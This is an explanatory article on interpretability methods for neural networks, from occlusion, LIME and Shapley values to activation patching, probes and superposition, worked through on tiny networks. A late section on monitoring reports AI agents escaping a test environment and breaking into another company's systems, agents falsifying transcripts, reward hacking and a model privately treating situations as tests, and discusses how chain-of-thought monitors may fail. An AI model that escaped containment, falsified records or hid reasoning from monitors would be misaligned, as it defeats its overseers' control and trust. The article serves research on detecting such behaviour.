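# Why neural networks have their own interpretation methods: concepts in hidden layers and attribution by gradients

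## What is the difference between interpreting a model from outside and from inside?

Interpretability research develops methods for explaining why a machine-learning model gives a particular output. A model is a procedure, fitted to data by a computer, that turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, into an output, such as a class or a number. Some interpretation methods only require running the model. They change the input and explain the model from how the output changes. Researchers call these methods model-agnostic because the same code works on any model, such as a decision tree or a neural network. Model-specific methods read the internals of one kind of model. In a neural network, these are the numbers it computes between input and output, and how fast the output changes as those numbers change.

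### A network as a chain of layers

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights. In many networks the non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their elements are called units. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. In a classifier, the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

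A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), f = h1 − h2

For the input (0.3, 0.4), the sum is 0.7, so h1 is 0.7. The second unit receives 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0. The hidden values are therefore (0.7, 0), and the output f is 0.7. This calculation from input to output is called the forward pass. In general, f equals x1 + x2 when that sum is between 0 and 1, and stays at 0 below that range and at 1 above it.

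The gradient of f is the list of rates at which f changes as each input changes slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, starting at the output. In the small network, f rises at rate 1 with h1 and falls at rate 1 with h2, so the gradient at the hidden layer is (1, −1). The next step back goes through ReLU, which leaves a unit's rate unchanged if the unit received a positive number and sets it to zero if the unit received a negative one. At (0.3, 0.4), the first unit received 0.7 and the second −0.3, so only h1 contributes to the gradient. Both inputs feed h1 with weight 1, so the gradient with respect to the inputs is (1, 1). A single backward pass computes the rates for every input and every hidden unit.

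Backpropagation is best known for its use in training, where it computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to its weights. *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart et al., 1986) described it as a learning procedure and observed that the hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain". Interpretation methods hold the weights fixed and use the same algorithm to compute how an output depends on the inputs or the activations.

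Networks in practical use are much larger. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies an eight-layer network that sorts photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 classes. The network is convolutional, meaning that a layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map, and the first layer alone has 96 of them, so nobody can follow the network's arithmetic by hand.

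### Methods that only vary the input

In the *Methods Overview* chapter of his online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar gives a general recipe for model-agnostic methods: sample some data, intervene on it, collect the model's predictions and aggregate them. The chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes a simple example. The plot shows how the average prediction changes when one or two features are set to different values throughout a dataset. Other methods explain one prediction at a time. They return an attribution, which is a score for each input feature's contribution to the output.

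Occlusion is the most direct of these. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph, ran the classifier at each position and recorded the probability of the correct class. The probability dropped where the square covered something that mattered to the classification. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. The result depends on the size of the square. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on a method for image classifiers, compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settles on 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

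In the small network, occlusion means setting one input to zero. At (0.3, 0.4), removing x1 lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.4, so x1 scores 0.3. Removing x2 lowers it to 0.3, so x2 scores 0.4. The scores add up to the output here, but not at (1, 1), where the output is 1 and stays 1 after removing either input alone. Occlusion therefore gives both inputs a score of 0, although removing both would lower the output to 0.

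One way around this problem is to remove features in many different combinations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which does this in five steps.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are words; for images they are superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike.
2. Generate several thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
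3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which parts were present, and allow it only a limited number of non-zero coefficients.

In one of the first demonstrations of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that is not a neural network, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's coefficients, which are the attribution, showed that the prediction for one post depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the high accuracy came partly from an accident of the dataset.

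LIME's linear model is an approximation, and it may not match the original model even at the input being explained. For example, suppose LIME is applied to the small network at (1, 1), using all four combinations of present and absent inputs with equal weight. The best linear fit is 0.25 + 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2, where z1 and z2 are 1 if the corresponding input is present and 0 if it is absent. When both inputs are present, this formula gives 1.25, while the network gives 1.

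Shapley values remove that mismatch. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the features one at a time in some order and crediting each with the change in output at the moment it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. At (1, 1), whichever input arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. For d features, with v(S) standing for the output when only the features in the set S are present, the value of feature i is

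φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before feature i in a random order. The second is the change that i makes when it joins S.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula, taking v(S) to be the expected output given the values of the features in S. They proved that, among attributions that take the form of a linear model over present and absent features, only Shapley values have three properties. First, the scores plus a base value sum to the model's output. Second, a missing feature scores zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, that feature's score does not fall. Their model-agnostic procedure, Kernel SHAP, is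 LIME's regression with different weights. It gives infinite weight to the combinations with every feature present and with none present, which forces the linear model to match the real one on both. In the example above, the fit becomes 0 + 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2, which gives the correct output of 1 for the intact input.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) scores pixels without fitting a linear model. It multiplies an image by many random masks, runs the classifier on each masked image and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks that leave that pixel visible. Masking pixels independently would require far too many samples, and tiny pixel-level changes can disturb a classifier in odd ways. The method therefore draws each mask on a coarse grid, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount.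 The enlargement leaves some pixels partly dimmed, so describing the score as a plain average is a slight simplification, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows in its derivation. In one example, a network had detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

RISE scores are on a different scale from Shapley values. In the small network at (0.3, 0.4), with each input kept half the time, x1 scores 0.5 and x2 scores 0.55. A third input that the network ignored would score 0.35, the average output over all masks, so only the differences between RISE scores indicate importance.

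All of these methods run the model many times and need a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent. A grey square placed over part of an image can itself affect the output. According to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), blanking out part of a tissue slide creates a patch that resembles no tissue, which distorts the attribution. Petsiuk and colleagues similarly found that an oval region of a photograph, pasted onto a plain canvas, could lead a classifier to report a balloon. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. In the small network, for example, the two Shapley values at (1, 1) are 0.5 each if an absent input takes its value from the baseline (0, 0). With (1, 0) as the baseline, both are zero, because the output there is already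 1.

### Molnar's two reasons for looking inside

Methods that treat the model as a sealed function have a practical advantage. The position paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) points out that they keep the explanation separate from the model, so one can replace either and keep the other. A team can swap a random forest for a neural network and keep using the same plots. These methods are also the only option for someone who can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but cannot see inside it.

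In *Neural Network Interpretation*, Molnar accepts that model-agnostic methods work on neural networks but gives two reasons for having special methods as well. First, networks learn features and concepts in their hidden layers, and finding these requires special tools. A concept is a property that people can recognise, such as "striped" or "French". Second, methods that use gradients can explain a prediction with less computation than methods that look at the model "from the outside". The current edition of the book also gives both reasons.

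Molnar adds that most of the other methods in the book are meant for tables, while images and text require different ones. This is true of partial dependence plots, which vary one column and average the results. That makes sense for a column such as age or income, which means the same thing in every row, but not for the pixel in the top left corner, whose meaning changes from one photograph to the next. Molnar's remark is less accurate for methods that explain single predictions, since Zeiler and Fergus designed occlusion for images, Petsiuk and colleagues designed RISE for them too, and LIME handled both text and images from the start.

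LIME has a limit on images that is relevant to Molnar's first reason, and Ribeiro and colleagues pointed it out themselves. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of superpixels can explain the label, because the sepia tone is not in any one region. An explanation has to refer to the property "sepia", which a list of input regions cannot do. A person could guess the property and test the guess from outside by tinting photographs, but this is harder when the property is one that nobody has thought of.

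### Where one looks and how one measures

Molnar's two reasons concern two separate choices. The first is where to look, at the inputs or at a hidden layer. The second is how to measure, by perturbation (changing something and rerunning the model) or by computing a gradient. People often confuse these choices, treating "inside" as if it meant both hidden layers and gradients. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort published methods by what they score and by which technique they use. They find the same techniques used on input features and on internal components. They also include a third target, the training examples. Combining the two places with the two techniques gives four combinations, and the small network at (0.3, 0.4) can illustrate each.

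| | Perturbation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Occlusion: set x1 to 0, and the output falls from 0.7 to 0.4 | Saliency map: the output responds to x1 and x2 at rates (1, 1) |
| Hidden layer | Activation patching: give h2 its value from another input, (1, 1), and the output moves from 0.7 to −0.3 | Grad-CAM: uses rates at a hidden layer, which here are (1, −1) for h1 and h2 |

A saliency map is a heatmap of the gradient of a class logit with respect to the pixels. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass earlier, usually at the last convolutional layer. It weights each feature map there by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heatmap (Molnar, *Saliency Maps*).

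*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. The procedure uses no gradients. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, the experimenter feeds in the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and one word position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere.

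Perturbing a hidden layer still requires a definition of absence. *DD-CAM* (2026) presents setting internal units to zero as a natural baseline, in contrast to the blurs and grey patches that input methods rely on. This is partly justified, since a ReLU unit often outputs zero in normal operation. But combinations of activations can still be unnatural. For example, the small network cannot produce the patched output of −0.3 in the table for any input, because h2 is never 1 when h1 is only 0.7.

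The gradient at the inputs describes only how a network's output depends on its inputs, although computing it exactly by backpropagation requires access to the layers. This combination is the most likely to mislead someone who equates gradients with looking inside. An outsider could approximate the gradient by raising x1 by 0.01 and seeing the output rise by 0.01. A second network, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x1 + x2)), gives the same output as the first for every input, but at (0.3, 0.4) its two hidden units hold 0.7 and 0.3, where the first network's hold 0.7 and 0. The input gradient is (1, 1) in both, so telling the networks apart requires looking at their hidden units. Sarpong and Commey list this as a desirable property called implementation invariance, which means that networks that compute the same function should receive the same attribution. An input gradient can therefore support Molnar's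 second reason, explanation with less computation, but not the first.

Some methods fall between the four combinations. Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passes contributions backward through the layers but still returns scores for the inputs. In their occlusion experiment, Zeiler and Fergus changed the input but also measured the effect inside the network. As the grey square moved over the photograph, they recorded the total activation of the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. Covering the Pomeranian's face lowered both this activation and the probability of the right label. For a photograph of a car, however, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

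## What do hidden layers contain that inputs and outputs do not show?

Someone who could only cover parts of Zeiler and Fergus's car photograph and read the model's probabilities would have found that the classification depended on the wheel, but would have had no reason to suspect that a feature map responded to the text. The outputs of any network, no matter how many we collect, do not determine what its hidden layers represent, and two very small networks are enough to prove it.

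### Two networks, one function

In the small network used so far, the second hidden unit holds the amount by which x1 + x2 exceeds 1, and the output is the first unit minus the second. We will call this network the excess network.

The alternative mentioned earlier, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x1 + x2)), starts with the same first unit. Its second unit subtracts the first unit's output from 1, so it holds the amount by which the sum falls short of 1. The network's output is 1 minus that amount. We call this the shortfall network.

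| x1 + x2 | First unit (both networks) | Second unit, excess network | Second unit, shortfall network | Output (both networks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs agree for every possible input, not only for these four sums. If the sum s is negative, the excess network computes 0 − 0 and the shortfall network computes 1 − 1. If s is between 0 and 1, they compute s − 0 and 1 − (1 − s). If s is above 1, they compute s − (s − 1) and 1 − 0. Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and RISE all work from outputs, so they give both networks the same explanation, no matter how many inputs are used.

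Input gradients do no better. The rate at which f changes with x1 is, by definition, the value that

[f(x1 + ε, x2) − f(x1, x2)] / ε

approaches as ε shrinks to zero. Every term in this expression is an output of the model, so two networks with the same outputs must have the same input gradient. Here it is (1, 1) when the sum is between 0 and 1, and (0, 0) when the sum is outside that range. (When the sum is exactly 1, the function has a corner and no gradient. Software usually takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, and backpropagation then returns (1, 1) for the excess network and (0, 0) for the shortfall network. That difference comes from the convention.) Computing the input gradient by backpropagation saves time but adds no information.

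The two networks give different outputs once someone changes a hidden unit or a weight. Setting the second unit to zero at a sum of 0.7 leaves the excess network's output at 0.7 but raises the shortfall network's output to 1. At a sum of 2, the same change doubles the excess network's output and leaves the shortfall network's output unchanged. Weakening the connection from the second unit to the output by a tenth affects the excess network only for sums above 1, and the shortfall network only for sums below 1. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations can be "equivalent observationally while disagreeing interventionally".

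A network computes its hidden layers from the input, so they cannot add information about the input, but they can keep information that the output loses. Sums of 1.5 and 2 both produce an output of 1, but the first unit still distinguishes them. Hidden layers also show which of many possible calculations the network performs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might add and carry, but the transformer used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Its correct answers would not have suggested this strategy, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

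### The same skull, drawn in two ways

The excess and shortfall networks could be seen as a contrived pair, so they may not show how much networks with the same behaviour usually differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares larger networks that differ far more. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour. A hidden unit's activations across all pixels also form a picture, so one can look at every unit.

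The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Visitors chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and wiring of the parents' networks to produce the next generation. One line of descent produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it to draw the same skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error, and the resulting skull looks identical to the first.

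In the bred network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appears in an early layer and persists through the later ones. Different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network uses only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network contains a patchwork of fine-grained patterns that look little like a skull, and the two halves of the image do not become symmetric until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" and "entangled". "Fractured" means that several disconnected parts of the network handle what could be one regularity, such as symmetry. "Entangled" means that parts that should be independent affect each other.

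Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights and redrew the picture each time. In the bred network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight only distorted the picture. They chose the printed examples to show each network at its best and published the full set with their code. They also considered whether the trained network might have equally tidy features that do not line up with its units, but they still found disorder when they looked along other directions, including random directions in the space of weights.

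This experiment shows that two networks can match on every input and still differ greatly inside. It is weaker evidence about large models, because each network learned only one image and the bred network had a history of human selection that the trained one lacked. For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely on indirect signs. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. This suggests that it used separate procedures for adding different things. However, the test uses only inputs and outputs, and Kumar and colleagues accept that such signs fade as models grow. They argue that the fracture may remain even then. If so, more such questions would not settle the matter, and somebody would have to examine the hidden layers.

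### Matching units to concepts

A hidden unit in a photograph classifier responds to many thousands of images, so looking at one picture per unit is not enough. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early systematic way to label such units. It uses a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that belong to a concept. A "unit" here is a whole feature map, and the method labels it in four steps.

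1. Run the network on all the images and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. In each image x, mark the region where the unit exceeds that level, after enlarging the feature map to the size of the image. Call this region M(x).
4. For each concept c, compare M(x) with the region L(x) that carries the label c.

The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

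IoU = sum over images of |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / sum over images of |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one. If a unit marks 50 pixels, a lamp covers 100 and the two overlap in 20, the score is 20/130, or about 0.15. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

That threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area. It is low partly because the 0.5% rule keeps the unit's region small. If a concept fills 5% of all pixels, even a unit whose marked region lies entirely inside the concept scores only 0.1. Moving the threshold changes the number of detectors, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer paper on the same method, reports that the ranking of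 networks stays stable.

The researchers had trained AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, to recognise types of scene. To check the labels, they asked human raters about this network. The table shows how many units had a human-written description that raters accepted, grouped by type of description.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
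|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects make up more than half of the interpretable units in the fifth. The training labels named only scenes, but the network still developed units that detect lamps and beds. Raters accepted fewer of the automatic labels than of the descriptions written by people: 37% against 82% in the first layer, and 71% against 91% in the fifth. Some disagreements were about emphasis. For example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk", and a person described it as "horizontal lines".

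The training task also affects what a layer contains. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs contained no colour.

### Rotating a layer

The individual units in AlexNet's fifth layer are easier to interpret than random mixtures of them. Bau and colleagues tested this by multiplying the activations of the layer's 256 units by a random rotation matrix, which makes each new unit a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations produced smaller drops. Earlier work had suggested that random mixtures would be just as easy to interpret as single units, in which case the number should have stayed about the same.

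Rotating the fifth layer's activations changes none of the network's outputs if the later layers are modified to undo the rotation first. The original and rotated networks are therefore another pair like the excess and shortfall networks, but made from a working classifier. They classify every photograph identically, yet one matches five times as many concepts as the other.

The rotated layer still contains its concepts, however. If one unit responded to lamps before the rotation, its signal is now spread across many units, and the right weighted sum recovers it exactly. Network dissection measures how well concepts line up with individual units, so a low count does not mean that the concepts are missing. Training can have an effect similar to a rotation. Adding batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, left AlexNet with far fewer detectors, although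 its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

The method also misses any concept not on its list. It keeps only the best label for each unit, but Sharkey and colleagues note that many units respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, superposition, is that layers store more concepts than they have units.

### Probes, and what a probe might learn by itself

A probe is a small classifier that takes a layer's activations as input, and it can find a concept that is spread over many units. The researcher keeps the network's weights fixed, collects activations for examples with known labels, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Rotating the layer's activations does not affect what a linear probe can find, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives the same scores.

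In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to study hidden layers. They found that the classes became easier to separate with each layer. They saw this as an indirect result of training, which requires the classes to be linearly separable at the last layer.

A successful probe shows that a concept is available in the activations, but not that the network uses it. In the shortfall network, adding the two hidden values and subtracting 1 gives the excess exactly (2 + 0 − 1 = 1 for a sum of 2, and 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0 for a sum of 0.7). A linear probe would therefore find the excess there, although no step of that network computes it. Testing whether a network uses a concept requires changing the activations and observing the output.

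A more basic objection is that the probe may have learned the concept by itself. With enough units and training data, a probe that reads raw pixels becomes an image classifier in its own right, and its success shows only that the pixels contain the image. The same can happen at a hidden layer that preserves most of its input.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No rule of grammar can predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy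 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learns random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The comparison can also change conclusions about where a network represents something. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise each word's tag.

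Control tasks have been criticised for giving a word the same tag every time, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task unlike natural language, and that the best model for it is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on random tags, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that the representation itself may contain the information the control task requires. A layer that encodes the identity of each word will help a probe with any word-by-word task, even if the tags are random.

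I would be wrong to treat selectivity as proof, then.

 

Low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a probe, but high selectivity rules out only one way of being misled. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore claims too much when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

Researchers now adapt the controls to the mistake they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on hidden states from a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to predict whether patching a given state will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.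 All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, both large on that scale.

Probes also have practical uses. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that reward hacking, or earning a task's reward by cheating, comes with a clear internal signal that probes can detect in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. "Know" is also a strong word, since a probe only shows that the signal and the cheating occur together.

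### When models write down less of their reasoning

For language models, the difference between outputs and hidden layers has become a practical concern. A model's chain of thought is part of its output, so anyone who can read the output can check it for signs of trouble, but only as long as the important reasoning appears in the text.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how networks work, but it now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is the concern that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor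 than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that tools for inspecting activations have become more urgent. One such tool is the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

OpenAI's own research supports the same conclusion. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Base models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase its control over the written reasoning. The researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models scale, but call both measures imperfect proxies. The results show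 a growing opportunity for hidden reasoning but not how often it happens, since a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. When they applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, though its output did not mention this. This matters for testing because a model might behave differently when it does not think it is being tested. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

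### When behaviour is enough

Kumar and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument by asking why it should matter how the network draws the skull if the picture looks right. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants the picture, since two networks that give the same output for every input are interchangeable until somebody retrains or edits them. It does matter when nobody can check every input. The skull has a fixed number of pixels, so all of them can be checked, but a language model can receive more prompts than anyone could test, and two models that give the same outputs on every test may differ on the next prompt.

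Even so, outside tests can reveal a lot about a model. Korbak, Mikulik and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for them in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, arguing that reading a model's written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour is a promising safety method. They recommend investing in it alongside other methods, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as development practices change.

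An incident in July 2026 offers some support. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a report quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI states that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor was not running at the time, so this is the company's estimate. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed, though only on a small scale.

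As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations during that incident, and it is unclear how much doing so would have helped. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly. Henry quotes the team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which include long tasks that agents carry out in complex environments.

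Examining hidden layers is also better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". A probe for deception can miss a form of deception that was not in its training examples. Behavioral tests have the same weakness, since a model that passes them may still fail on an input that nobody tried. Researchers often use behavioral tests to check what they find in hidden layers, or the reverse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, tested their readings of Claude's activations partly by changing the prompts and observing what the model did.

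## How are concepts discovered in hidden layers, and are they real?

Network Dissection and probes both need a list of concepts in advance, so neither can find a concept that isn't on the list. Other methods look for patterns in the activations first and name them afterwards. Finding a pattern this way is fairly easy, but it is much harder to show that the pattern comes from the network rather than from the method or the person interpreting the results.

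### Drawing what excites a unit

Feature visualisation keeps the network's weights fixed and changes an input until a chosen unit's activation is as high as possible. The search starts from random noise. At each step it computes the gradient of the unit's activation h with respect to the input x, and moves the input a small distance η along it:

x ← x + η · (gradient of h at x)

In an image classifier, a few hundred steps usually turn the noise into an image with recognisable parts, such as stripes for one unit and eyes for another.

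The excess network from earlier shows two practical difficulties. Its second unit computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). At (0.6, 0.6), the gradient is (1, 1), and each step that adds 0.5 to both inputs raises the unit's output by 1, from 0.2 to 1.2 to 2.2 and so on without end, so the search needs a limit. If both inputs have to stay between 0 and 1, as pixels do, the search stops at (1, 1). A search that starts from (0, 0) never moves, because the unit outputs 0 everywhere nearby and the gradient is zero. Researchers get around this by maximising the value before ReLU instead of the value after it.

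With photographs, a great many images excite any given unit, and most look like static to a person. To get a readable picture, researchers shift or blur the image slightly between optimisation steps, or penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. These techniques favour natural-looking pictures, so the result is clear partly because of the researchers' choices. A single run also finds only one way to excite the unit, so researchers usually compare the results of several runs with the real photographs that excite it most.

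Some units fail this comparison because the inputs that activate them most strongly seem to have nothing in common. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), the most famous example is a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. If most units are like this, labelling them one by one will not explain a network.

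### Three concepts in two units

The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a layer stores more concepts than it has units. Each concept gets a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across the units, and the directions overlap. The smallest interesting case has three concepts in two units, with directions 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87), d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

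The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. We can read a concept back by multiplying the activation by the concept's direction, unit by unit, adding the products and applying ReLU. Before ReLU, the sum of products is 1 for a direction multiplied by itself and −0.5 for any two different directions.

| Concepts present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
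|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, it is recovered exactly, because ReLU removes the negative readings for the other two. When two are present at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so both read as 0.5. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel out, and the layer's activations are the same as when none is present. Unit 1 is polysemantic because it changes with every concept.

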